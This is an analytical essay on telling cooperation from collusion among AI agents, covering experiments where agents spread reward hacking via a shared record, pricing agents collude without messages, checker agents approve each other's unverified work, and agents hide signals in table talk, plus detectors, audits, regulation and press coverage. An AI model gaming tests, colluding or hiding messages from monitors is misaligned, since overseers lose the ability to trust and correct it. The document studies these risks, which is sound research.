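DeepMind's agents learned to cheat from a library that everyone could read, and a larger set of experiments suggests that this was not due to chance. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The agents were told not to write code merely to satisfy the test. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent did so anyway, compared with 94 per cent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record and 4 per cent of agents that had seen only honest work there.

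A public record of misconduct can teach others how to do it, even when the misconduct is caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheating in the record also cheated.

Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the percentages may not apply to agents in ordinary use.

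The best reply comes from the same experiments. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, only 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record didn't say whether the cheat had passed, but 82 per cent cheated if the record marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and ensuring that warnings arrive before then. DeepMind's library did roughly the reverse, publishing whatever the checker let through before the warnings came. An open channel may be much safer if something checks what enters the shared record, though a good check is easier to devise for code than for a business negotiation.

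### Collusion without a channel, and in plain sight

Rules about communication channels don't cover agents that collude without using one. The pricing agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* raised their prices without exchanging messages. *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a similar result from researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech, who had pairs of agents check each other's work. Agents were allowed to approve a partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but their chat was too limited to send one, so agents that followed the rule earned nothing. At least some collusion occurred in 94 per cent of the task sequences. Pairs running on Gemini 3.7 Flash usually agreed openly to approve each other's work, while pairs running on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly did so without discussing it, so someone reading the chat would have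 missed most of the Claude pairs.

Supporters of the policy can reply that an overseer should watch what agents do as well as what they write. A program that checked whether the log had arrived before each approval would have caught both kinds of pair. The enforced rules in the Cournot market worked on conduct alone, with no messages to read.

But a rule about conduct has to specify which conduct is unwelcome, which is the decision that rules about channels seemed to avoid. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues decided in advance that two firms shouldn't divide up their products. A system that detected and fined the same pattern elsewhere would also fine two fishing fleets that each kept to their own waters to protect the stock.

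Collusion can even take place in the open. Idowu and colleagues recount how container shipping companies signalled future price rises to one another through public announcements. Anyone could read these, including the European Commission, which protected buyers by making the companies stop publishing such plans.

One answer, as with a register of agents, is to let the overseer see everything and rivals see little. This would have dealt with the shipping announcements, but it would also lose some of what was most encouraging in the DeepMind study, where agents caught one another cheating because they could all see the library.

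Finally, a recorded agreement can still do harm. If the two sellers' agents use a monitored channel to agree to charge 8, the buyers lose 30 a day, just as they would if the agreement were secret. The record would make the agreement much easier to prove, and the buyers might recover their money. But a record would prove just as clearly that the two fleets had agreed to hold back their catch, and the authority would need a reason to punish one agreement and not the other.

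## Whether cooperation and collusion can be told apart in a rule

A rule that punished the sellers' agreement but allowed the fleets' would have to state what makes the first one collusion. A government also needs to distinguish acceptable cooperation from collusion if it funds research on cooperative agents, warns officials about collusion, tests for both, or restricts hidden channels. Researchers have proposed at least five tests for making this distinction, and the tests classify even ordinary cases differently.

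### Secrecy, unwanted cooperation and harm to people

Hammond and colleagues note that collusion has no universal definition, but the word generally refers to secretive cooperation that harms someone else. Most classic examples also break a law, a rule or an ethical standard. This is close to the everyday meaning, and an investigator can often find out whether the parties hid what they were doing and who was harmed.

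Hammond and colleagues prefer to define collusion among AI systems broadly, as unwanted cooperation, which requires neither secrecy nor a victim. Idowu and colleagues similarly call collusion "cooperative behavior that is undesired", though they add that other definitions usually require several actors to break rules or norms for their own advantage.

Another test is whether the cooperation harms people. The Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1*, a short summary of a workshop session with Lewis Hammond, describes collusion as cooperation between AI agents that "negatively affects humans". By this test, cooperation that harms another AI agent isn't collusion unless it also harms people.

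Hammond also co-wrote a 2023 paper with Foxabbott and colleagues that defined collusion differently again. They left out secrecy, because the victims lose just as much when the colluders act openly, and intention, because they didn't want to assume that software has any. Their definition compares two ways of playing the same game, and counts the second as collusive relative to the first if every colluder gains and every victim loses. The sellers' move from a price of 5 to a price of 8 meets this definition. Hammond, one of the field's leading researchers, has been involved with three different definitions, which suggests that the question is far from settled.

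### Communication and harm

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, needed a definition precise enough to build a detector on. Under their Definition 4.7, a group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if it meets three conditions:

1. Communication: all the members have communicated with one another by that time. Messages relayed by other agents count, and so does observing what another agent did earlier.
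2. Harmful actions: the communication induces every member to take the harmful action at that time.
3. Causality: for each acting agent, there is some communication without which it would not have taken the harmful action.

The definition assumes that every action is either harmful or socially beneficial, and Rose and colleagues explain that an outside party, such as a platform's operator, decides which. Foxabbott and colleagues had relied on the agents' own gains and losses, but Rose and colleagues didn't want to, because it isn't clear that language models have consistent preferences. They point out that the attack on Hugging Face clearly harmed the company but left no agent obviously better or worse off.

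To check the causality condition, an investigator would have to rerun events without the communication, which is often impossible. In practice, Rose and colleagues therefore use a weaker version, Definition 4.7′, which drops that condition. Under this definition, a group colludes at time *t* if all its members have communicated with one another by *t* and every member takes the harmful action at *t*, whether or not the communication caused the action.

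The missing condition can change whether an action counts as collusion. Suppose two petrol stations both raise their prices on the morning after the wholesale price jumps. Each has seen the other's past prices, so by this definition they have communicated. If the outside party has listed high prices as harmful, the stations collude under the weaker version but not under the full one, because each would have raised its price anyway. Almost any two competitors watch each other, so under the weaker version, whether they collude depends mostly on which actions the outside party lists as harmful.

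Detection can work well once somebody has decided what to look for. Rose and colleagues trained detectors on the internal activity of models in a simulated committee, where some agents had instructions to steer the vote. They then tested the detectors on a blackjack game in which one agent signalled the card count to another through harmless-looking table talk. On each of four models, the best detector scored 0.99 to 1.00 at separating colluding games from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts and was given a few examples caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

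But the researchers knew which agents were colluding because they had told them to. The detectors transferred only partly to other researchers' simulations, where agents colluded without being told to. Better detectors of this kind could find more of what people have already labelled as collusion, but people would still have to do the labelling.

### The Colosseum audit

*Colosseum* measures collusion as damage to a goal that people have set for a group of agents. Let *F* be the score that the group should maximise. A coalition of two or more agents is "Δ-collusive" if

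*F*(*b*) − *F*(*s*, *r*) ≥ Δ

Here *b* is the best set of choices all the agents could make together, *s* is what the coalition chooses, and *r* is what the remaining agents would choose without collusion. Δ is a threshold above zero. Since the best choices are usually uncertain, an auditor can use the result of a normal run in place of *b*.

The researchers gave language-model agents three kinds of joint task: dividing up software jobs, moving patients and supplies between hospitals, and scheduling meetings. In the main experiment, two agents with ordinary instructions also had a private channel, which the researchers presented in the same way as the public one. The researchers tested nineteen models with and without the private channel, from the same ten starting points. In another version, they told the pair to maximise their own combined reward.

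The audit measured the pair's conduct by coalition advantage, which is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the pair. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have had by choosing differently while all the others kept their choices. If the others each had a regret of 3 and each member of the pair had a regret of 1, the advantage would be 2. GPT-5.4 also read the pair's messages and scored them for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 5.

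| Change from runs without a private channel | Private channel only | Also told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained any advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose talk score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven of the 19 models showed some gain, but around half would do so if the channel made no difference. The average gain in advantage across all 19 was 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the private channel had no detectable effect on conduct. It did affect talk, raising the average score by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). GPT-4.1 mini gained a statistically significant advantage in a follow-up with 50 starting points, but the researchers had picked it because its first result was high. They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having another channel.

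People who read the same conversations didn't always agree on what they had seen. Three annotators scored 36 transcripts on several questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.76 on whether collusion had occurred and 0.51 on whether agents had planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. Even the collusion question left room for doubt, because a score of 2 meant coordination that "could be normal cooperation".

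A more basic limitation is that the formula's result depends on the goal chosen. If *F* is the buyers' surplus in the example of the two sellers, charging 8 lowers it from 50 to 20, which counts as collusion at any threshold up to 30. If *F* is the total for buyers and sellers, it stays at 100, so charging 8 does not count as collusion. If *F* is the sellers' combined profit, competing at 5 lowers it from its maximum of 80 to 50, so ordinary competition would count as collusion.

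A coalition can also help itself without lowering the group's score. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to raise their own reward while leaving the total unchanged. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, and the group did about as well as in honest runs. This is why *Colosseum* also lets an auditor replace *F* with coalition advantage. A low score can also have an innocent explanation, such as two clumsy agents claiming the same job.

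### Five cases

It helps to apply all five tests to the same cases:

- Two sellers' agents watch each other's public prices and keep their own prices high, without exchanging messages.
- Delivery companies' agents share their routes so that their vans don't block one another.
- Agents taking a safety exam swap answers in private.
- Several agents confer in private and then truthfully report another agent for cheating.
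- Agents negotiating for two states reach a trade deal in confidential talks, and the deal costs a third state's exporters money.

The verdicts below follow from the wording of each definition. The fourth test column uses Rose and colleagues' weaker version. "Unwanted" refers to the definition that Hammond and colleagues share with Idowu and colleagues.

| Case | Secret and costly to others | Unwanted | Harmful to people | Communication and harm | Damage to the set goal |
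|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High prices without messages | No | Yes for buyers, no for owners | Yes | Yes | Depends on the goal |
| Shared delivery routes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Swapped exam answers | Yes | Yes | Not directly | Yes | Depends on the goal |
| Joint report of a cheat | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on the goal |
| Deal that costs a third state | Yes | No for two states, yes for the third | Yes | Depends on the judge | Depends on the goal |

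The usual meaning of collusion requires secrecy, so it doesn't cover the pricing agents. Customers need to see their prices, so rivals can see them too. Rose and colleagues' definition does cover them because it treats watching a rival's past prices as communication. This seems reasonable, since seeing those prices helped the agents in the experiments keep their own high.

In the exam example, the test of harm to people gives the odd result, because nobody is harmed when the agents swap answers. The harm comes later, if the developer trusts the scores and releases an unsafe system. A rule that applied only after someone was harmed would therefore come too late for many of the safety methods that depend on AI systems not cooperating. Under the test of damage to the goal, swapping helps if the goal is to get many correct answers, but does damage if the goal is to measure each agent accurately.

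Agents that privately report a cheat are colluding in the usual sense of the word, because they act secretly and at another agent's expense, but few people would accept that label. Human institutions often protect this kind of secrecy. Idowu and colleagues mention a 2019 European Union directive that requires safe channels for whistleblowers, and an anonymous, encrypted reporting tool that the European Commission runs. Judging agents by their set goal can again count against reporting, because agents that watch one another may get less of their main work done.

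The report also has to be true. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to file false reports against competitors. Two agents that did this together would be colluding by most of the tests, although their messages could look much like those of honest whistleblowers. An official would have to investigate the accusation before deciding whether the agents had cooperated or colluded.

The trade deal is collusion under the usual meaning and under the test of harm to people. Calling such deals collusion can't be right as a general rule, because many ordinary agreements between states leave another state worse off. Whether the deal is unwanted depends on which government one asks. Rose and colleagues' definition needs an outside party to judge the harm, and the three states may not accept anyone in that role.

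All the tests give the same result only for the delivery agents, and a single message could change that. Suppose one agent writes, "You take the streets north of the river and we'll take the south." This could be sensible routing, or the two companies could be dividing up their customers. In 2025 the European Commission fined Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined €329 million. According to Idowu and colleagues, they had allocated geographic markets between them, exchanged sensitive information and agreed not to poach each other's staff. To judge the agents' message, an official would need to know whether a customer north of the river could still order from the company serving the south.

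### What a regulator would have to decide

A regulator that defined collusion as unwanted cooperation would first have to say whose wishes count. In the attack on Hugging Face this was easy, because neither the developer nor the victim wanted the agents to work together. But when agents cooperate to keep prices high, their owners may want them to. Letting a platform's operator decide doesn't necessarily help. If a marketplace took a tenth of all sales, it would earn 8 a day when the two sellers held their price at 8 and 5 when they competed, so it would have little reason to put high prices on its list of harmful actions.

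A rule could use intent to separate conspiracy from coincidence, but intent is hard to ascribe to a simple trading program. What language models write might reveal their intent, but Rose and colleagues report that in one simulation the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 episodes of collusion. *Colosseum* found the reverse problem, which it calls "collusion on paper", where agents planned to collude but then often chose actions that weren't collusive. A rule based on what agents write would therefore miss many colluding agents and punish some that only planned to collude.

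A test based on harm avoids the question of intent, but it needs a baseline for what would have happened otherwise. The agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* settled on a price between the competitive one and the monopoly one, so their customers were worse off than under competition but better off than under monopoly. Researchers can calculate both prices in a laboratory experiment, but a regulator usually has to estimate them.

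Sometimes the baseline becomes visible only when something changes. Idowu and colleagues describe how three French mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012. The three then launched cheap brands of their own. Customers could then see what they had been missing, but a regulator looking at the market a few years earlier would have had nothing to compare it with.

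This difficulty will probably be common with AI agents. Idowu and colleagues expect that each field will need its own baseline, and point out that in new uses of AI nobody may know what normal competition looks like. If agents have set the prices in a market from the start, there are no earlier prices to compare theirs with.

A regulator could draw the line broadly and forbid anything suspicious. Participants in the Foresight Institute session warned that countermeasures might disrupt desired cooperation and lead to new surveillance tools. Idowu and colleagues similarly worry that agents facing heavy penalties would become too cautious to cooperate where it is useful.

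### Rules for one setting at a time

The best reply is that the law has managed without a general definition. Authorities forbid particular kinds of cooperation in particular settings, and they don't need a theory that also covers exams and treaties. In Australia, for example, two waste companies agreed to charge more for removing building and demolition waste. A court fined one AU$30 million and the other AU$3.5 million, and barred their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. The World Bank excluded a construction company for two years over collusive and fraudulent practices in an airport project in Madagascar.

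Public tenders show how a narrow rule can avoid the hard questions. Some authorities make each bidder sign a declaration that it hasn't consulted its competitors. The rule makes clear that the authority's objection to cooperation is the one that counts, because the authority is the buyer and has asked for separate bids. It also sets the baseline that each company works out its bid alone. As Idowu and colleagues explain, the declaration makes prosecution easier, since a company that signed it falsely has committed perjury. Nobody has to show that the winning price was too high or decide what collusion means in general.

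The approach works for some of the five cases. An examiner doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt to forbid candidates from sharing answers. An authority can let delivery companies share the positions of their vans but forbid them from dividing up customers. An operator of AI agents can protect truthful reports and punish false ones. Each rule names a setting, the conduct it forbids and someone to enforce it, so an official can apply it without deciding whether cooperation between AI agents is good or bad.

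This is a strong argument that governments need not wait for researchers to agree on a definition, since competition authorities and procurement offices can start from rules they already have. It gives less reason to think those rules are enough.

### How far this carries over to AI agents

Narrow rules should carry over best where a company is responsible for its agent and the rule forbids specific contact. A company that uses an agent to prepare a bid could still sign the declaration, but it would need to keep records of whom the agent had contacted, because its managers might not know. The declaration would then be about as reliable as those records, which agents sometimes falsify.

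A promise not to consult competitors also does not cover bids that match for another reason. Suppose two builders use agents based on the same model, and both agents conclude from public information, without any contact, that a high bid is safe. The buyer would pay as much as if the builders had agreed on their bids, but both builders could truthfully declare that they had not consulted a competitor.

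The silent pricing agents are a harder problem, because the rule would have to forbid something that sellers ordinarily do, such as looking at a rival's prices. A regulator could write a rule that doesn't mention "collusion" and instead forbids, for instance, pricing agents from using rivals' prices less than a day old. An official could check compliance without judging intent or estimating a competitive price. But the rule would also stop a seller from quickly matching a rival's discount, so the regulator would still need evidence that buyers gained more than they lost.

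Procurement offices and competition authorities have no traditional rules that could be adopted for many settings, such as one AI system approving another's work or thousands of agents sharing a message board. Developers can write rules for their own systems, but when the agents belong to several companies, someone else will have to write them. A general-purpose agent may also move between settings, planning deliveries in the morning and bidding for a contract in the afternoon. It would have to recognise that a message it was allowed to send to a rival's agent during the first task is not allowed during the second.

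AI agents should be easier to judge than people in one respect, because investigators can sometimes run copies of an agent again with its messages removed. They can't do the same with a cartel's managers to see how they would have acted without their meetings. Idowu and colleagues suggest such replays as part of an audit, and Rose and colleagues plan to use them to test the causality condition in one of their simulations. If the agents still charge high prices without the messages, the messages probably weren't the cause.

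Replays would need access to the models and a fairly accurate copy of the market, including its customers. The agents might also behave differently if they recognised that they were in a test, a possibility that *Colosseum* tried to reduce but didn't measure. Even a perfect replay would show only that the agents had influenced one another. Whether that influence was welcome would still depend on the rule for that setting. For a deal between two states at a third's expense, the states would first have to agree on a rule.

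## What officials and the public made of the two messages

Researchers have told officials both that AI systems should cooperate and that they may collude. There is very little evidence on whether this has left the officials who write rules for AI agents unsure what they are trying to prevent. Two searches for direct evidence found no case of an official misunderstanding the phrase "cooperative AI". The searches didn't look specifically for surveys, experiments on wording or officials' own statements, so such evidence may exist.

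The claim that officials were confused could mean three different things:

- They took "cooperative AI" to mean AI systems that side with one another against people.
- They took up one of the messages and dropped the other.
- They never met the two messages together.

Officials who think researchers want to build AI systems that conspire against people have misunderstood, and the field may need a different name. Officials who drop a message may have understood it but decided that it was another department's job. If people never received a message, researchers need to deliver it.

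It is reasonable to worry that AI systems will side against people. A checker that approves another agent's bad work is doing roughly that, and researchers want officials to worry about it. But it would be a mistake to think that the field of Cooperative AI is trying to bring this about.

### How newcomers reacted

The closest thing to direct evidence concerns people new to the field. In the comments under *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, a 2024 post by a Cooperative AI Foundation staff member, one reader was surprised to learn that researchers already studied collusion between AI systems. The reader had raised the idea with a couple of researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and it had seemed new to them too. The reader had evidently heard about cooperation but not the warning about collusion, although the founders had listed collusion among the possible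 harms four years earlier.

The blogger Hewson seems to see the two messages as belonging together. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI Through an LLM Lens*, he looks back on working through the field's ideas and calls cooperative capabilities "inherently dual-use", a point he says is "always worth mentioning" when people discuss cooperative AI.

Other readers know both ideas but disagree about how to define the words. One commenter on the forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* rejects the definition in the title and insists that collusion is a secret agreement, which is close to the word's everyday meaning. On this view, agents that work together on a large coding task are cooperating because they would willingly tell an outsider what they were doing. If they did the same thing on a message board they wanted to keep secret, they would be colluding.

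None of these people wrote that "cooperative AI" meant AI systems working together against humans. But they had all chosen to read about the subject, whereas a busy official may see little more than the field's name.

### What NIST asked for

Official documents provide indirect evidence. In February 2026 the American standards agency, NIST, published its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a short statement of its plans. NIST wants agents that "interoperate smoothly" and act securely for their users. It plans to support industry-led standards, reduce the barriers to shared protocols, and study how agents can prove their identity, so that people and agents can deal with one another safely. The statement doesn't mention collusion.

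NIST's interoperability plans do not show that it took up the message about cooperation and dropped the warning. Agents that interoperate can exchange messages and use each other's services, which they need to do to compete as well as to cooperate. A buyer's agent, for example, must be able to reach several sellers' agents to play them off against each other. There is also no sign that the plans came from Cooperative AI. NIST's stated aims are security, wide adoption and American dominance of the technology, and an agency could have these aims without having heard of the field.

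Earlier, in January, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had asked the public how to secure AI agents. In question 1(e), it asked which "threats, risks, or vulnerabilities" affected multi-agent systems in particular. It didn't ask about benefits, so respondents who left them out may only have been answering the question. Unprompted mentions of benefits are therefore more informative.

### What the filings told NIST

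Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation, discussed the two messages most fully. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, they wrote that agents may miscoordinate, come into conflict "or even secretly collude, just as humans would". These are the three failures in Hammond and colleagues' classification, and the paper links to their report. The CNAS researchers recommended that the government study each failure in realistic scenarios. In a single sentence, they called collaboration between agents "often desirable" and warned that agents' communication could conceal attempts to manipulate financial markets or undermine human oversight.

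At least one filing gave an American agency both messages, but its warning was narrower than the one researchers give. Hayum and colleagues put the warning under the heading "Secret Collusion" and relied on an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, in which language models hid messages in ordinary-looking text while equally capable systems monitored them. An official who read only this filing wouldn't learn that agents can keep prices high without sending any messages. Despite this omission, Hayum and colleagues don't seem to have been confused about cooperation.

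Anthropic (2026) wrote mostly about how problems can spread from one agent to another. If an attacker takes over one agent, others may trust what it passes on, and it may spread false information or "coordinated harmful behavior". Anthropic also said that using several agents can help, because a separate agent can handle suspicious material and limit the damage if something goes wrong. The filing covers good and bad joint behaviour without using the word "collusion". But the harmful behaviour it describes starts with a compromised agent, whereas two sellers' agents could keep prices high while working exactly as their owners hoped.

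Another part of the filing may explain why such cases are missed. Anthropic pointed out that NIST's guidance on AI security assumes that harm comes either from an outside attacker or from a person misusing the system. NIST's guide to handling cyber incidents gives seven examples, and each begins with "an attacker". The guidance has no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does harm. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent without email access that sends a message by editing a calendar invitation. Anthropic observed that whether such behaviour is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context that the agent can't see. It was writing about single agents, but the same is true of cooperation between agents. Someone trained to look for attackers could easily overlook collusion even if they understood what the word meant.

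The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry-supported nonprofit, wrote one line on the subject, which said that interaction between agents brings new risks and "opportunities for defenders" but didn't describe either. Its four main concerns were agents that misbehave, leak data, learn from corrupted data or have unsafe settings.

None of the ten main points in the Technology Policy Institute's overview of the comments is about cooperation or collusion between agents. The most widely shared worry was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Many filers also wanted agents to have verifiable identities. The Cooperative AI Foundation has also asked governments for identifiers, but the filers could have wanted them for security without knowing of its request. The overview's section on competition is about whether NIST's standards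 would favour some AI companies over others.

The overview lists 16 filings that answered question 1(e). It omits Anthropic's answer and the entire CNAS filing, so at least 18 organisations must have answered the question. Several of the others could have discussed collusion without it appearing in a list of ten main points.

| Document | Benefit of agents working together | Harm from agents working together | Names collusion |
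|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes, if interoperating counts | Only as a general need for security | No |
| Hayum and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, after an attack on one agent | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, for defenders | Yes, but unspecified | No |
| Technology Policy Institute | No | No | No |

All three filings in the table mention some benefit, although the question was only about threats, and one explicitly mentions collusion. Three filings out of more than 80 are too few to support a percentage, especially since they weren't chosen at random. They also show what companies and researchers told NIST, which may be quite different from what anyone at NIST thought about it.

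The British regulators' paper of March 2026 is better evidence about officials, because officials wrote it. It covered both the benefits and collusion, so at least some officials have encountered both messages and repeated them. But one of the regulators was a competition authority, so they may have found it easier than most officials to distinguish cooperation from collusion.

### What a missing word can show

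NIST may have said nothing about collusion because it dropped the warning, because it never received it, or because its officials were well aware of collusion but were writing about something else. The silence fits all three explanations equally well, and a rough calculation shows that it should do little to change anyone's mind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official who had never heard of AI collusion would leave it out of a page on agent standards 95 per cent of the time. An official who knew about it might still leave it out 80 per cent of the time, because the page was short and mostly about security. If both kinds of official seemed equally likely at first, the omission raises the probability that this one hadn't heard of collusion only slightly, from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent (0.95/(0.95 + 0.80)).

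A word's presence is stronger evidence than its absence, because the writer must have known the word, but it doesn't prove that the writer understood it as researchers do. Hayum and colleagues named collusion but covered only the secret kind, while Anthropic described something similar without naming it. A search for the word would therefore find it in the CNAS filing and not in Anthropic's, although the two filings overlap a good deal.

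### How the press described agents working together

Most people who heard about AI agents acting together in the autumn of 2026 probably learned of it from the news. Journalists used many different words for it, sometimes for the same events. In September, a startup called Emergence released the results of a simulation in which AI agents faced phishing attacks and misinformation. Semafor covered it in Angelo's *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (2026). A day later, Bloomberg published Barkley's *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026), which was apparently about the same simulation but didn't use the word "collude".

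Both choices are defensible. According to Barkley, the researchers said that agents had tried to conceal their actions and had developed a language that human observers found hard to follow. That could well be collusion in the everyday sense. But agents that vote to "kill" another agent are also in conflict with it, so any single headline would have left something out.

"Swarm" became a common word in descriptions of the attack on Hugging Face and related incidents. Deutscher (2026) used it in the headline *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*. CBS News explained the term in *What is an "AI swarm"*, telling readers that agents had a "remarkable ability to share information and knowledge" and that this should worry them. The founders of Cooperative AI wanted AI systems to have much the same ability, which they called communication. Someone who read the CBS piece and then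 heard about a field that helps AI systems cooperate might understandably be alarmed.

A few reports come close to describing cooperation itself as hostile to people:

- Homeland Security Newswire's *Artificial Altruism* had a subtitle about why rogue AIs "Helped Each Other, Not Humans".
- Rzeczpospolita opened its report on agents that approved each other's work by saying that the more agents cooperate, the more they tend to disregard human orders. In that experiment, agents that followed the rules earned nothing, which is a rather special kind of cooperation.
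- IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, from November, asked readers to imagine thousands of agents "working together" to break through digital defences, and compared the idea to a science-fiction nightmare.

These reports show that anyone who followed the news could have encountered the hostile reading, but they don't show that officials adopted it or that researchers' vocabulary contributed to it. The agents had worked together to attack a company, and a journalist could hardly describe that without making cooperation sound dangerous.

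The vocabulary may have come from the incident itself. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". The investigators chose the neutral word "collaboration" for their report's title, and Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* repeated it. The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026) described the same events in plain words.

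One report, *Sami svoji hakeri* on the Croatian site Monitor.hr, confused communication with collusion. It said that about 1,200 agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face. METR had counted only about 700 attackers, but Monitor.hr included every agent that used the message board. This was probably just a slip in a short summary, but an official who made the same mistake might conclude that agents that talk to one another are already colluding.

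Norwegian can link the two ideas more closely than English, in which "cooperation" and "collusion" sound different. The headline of *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026) reports that a test of AI agents' "samarbeidsevner", or ability to cooperate, led to "prissamarbeid", or price-fixing. Both words contain "samarbeid", the ordinary word for cooperation. A Norwegian reader may therefore be less surprised that good cooperators can fix prices, but it could also be harder to explain why one kind of "samarbeid" deserves public money.

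Some of the coverage was less gloomy. Kumari used "working together" for the tasks DeepMind had given its agents and "swarm" for the group through which their cheating spread, but also described agents that warned others about the cheating. Understanding AI reported OpenAI's announcement that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. The article discussed this alongside the Hugging Face attack and asked whether agents trained to collaborate might start working against their users' interests. Its readers got something close to both messages from news about a company's products rather than from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

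Most of these reports turned up in searches for "collude" and "swarm", so counting how often each word appears in them would be pointless. Even a proper sample would mainly show what journalists and their editors wrote, and someone would have to ask readers to find out what they understood.

### Officials' own statements

The few statements by officials in this coverage are about fears other than collusion. Alabama's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack an "AI lab leak", according to The Irish Times, and said it showed that fears about the technology were "not just theoretical". The phrase compares the attack to a virus escaping from a laboratory, which makes OpenAI's failure to contain its agents the main problem and puts little emphasis on how the agents worked together.

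In November, after a series of technology failures in the United States, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. IBTimes UK reports that he also said he was 98 per cent certain the incidents weren't cyberattacks, and described them as unrelated. Investigators pointed to ordinary causes such as a router installation and a software bug. Mullin's remark suggests that fear of powerful AI had reached senior officials, but there's no reason to think anyone's advice about cooperation had caused that fear.

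The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September, also seems to leave out agents acting together. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the accord's four commitments cover monitoring of models, an internal team to oversee the controls, outside assessments and a board committee.

The debate around the Accord suggests that an official who heard the words "AI", "cooperation" and "collusion" that autumn might reasonably have thought of AI companies rather than AI agents. The Center for AI Safety thinks the Accord may let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked AI companies to slow down together and acknowledged that they might need a government waiver to discuss it. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing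 to make their products worse and to improve them more slowly. An official who thought the messages were about companies would still be distinguishing cooperation from collusion, but would be regulating managers when the researchers meant software.

A Homeland Security Newswire article offers some support for the idea that officials hadn't heard the messages at all. It complains that few people outside the AI community noticed the reports on the Hugging Face attack, even though politicians and policymakers call AI the most transformative technology of their lifetimes. But this was one writer's impression within about ten days of the reports' publication, and the extensive later coverage makes it less convincing.

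### A study that would test for confusion

An experiment could test much of this. Researchers would randomly give each official one of three briefings of equal length. The first would describe work on AI agents that cooperate well, and the second would warn that agents may collude. The third would do both, and explain that the difference between cooperation and collusion depends on how outsiders fare and what the people responsible wanted. Half of the officials given the third briefing would read the warning first, to test whether the order matters as much as advocates of starting with the warning believe.

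Each official would then read ten short cases and decide whether the government should allow the cooperation or step in. Five would describe welcome cooperation, such as delivery companies' agents sharing the positions of their vans, or fishing fleets limiting their catch to protect the stock. The other five would describe unwelcome cooperation, such as agents swapping answers in a safety exam. Cases without an agreed answer, such as a trade deal that costs a third state money, would be worth discussing but shouldn't count towards the score.

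Researchers would have to score both kinds of mistake, allowing unwelcome cases and stopping welcome ones. An official who stopped everything would catch all five unwelcome cases but understand the distinction no better than one who allowed everything. A simple score is the percentage of unwelcome cases stopped minus the percentage of welcome cases stopped. Stopping everything gives 100 − 100 = 0. Stopping four of the five unwelcome cases and one of the five welcome ones gives 80 − 20 = 60.

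Each kind of confusion would then produce a different result. If the phrase "cooperative AI" suggests a conspiracy, officials who read only about cooperation should stop many of the welcome cases. To test this, the researchers would need to split that group in two and replace the phrase in one half's briefing with another, such as "AI agents that keep agreements". The officials who read "cooperative AI" should stop more of the welcome cases than those who read the alternative. Asking officials what cooperative AI is for, as an open question, would help to confirm the result. If officials tend to remember one message and forget the other, those who read both should resemble one of the other groups more closely when the researchers test them again a month later.

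To find out whether officials had already heard the two messages together, the researchers would need to question them before the briefing, because the briefing introduces both. They could give officials a list of subjects and ask which ones they had heard about, including a few invented subjects to identify people who tick everything.

The number of officials needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose 60 per cent of one group judge a particular case correctly and 75 per cent of another do. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

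(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

people, or nearly 450 for the three briefings. Comparing every pair of groups, or splitting them to test order and wording, would take more. A larger difference, from 50 to 80 per cent, would need only about 36 in each group. Trainee civil servants would be easier to recruit than senior officials, but they might have less experience of cartels or treaties. It would be sensible to report competition authorities separately from other departments.

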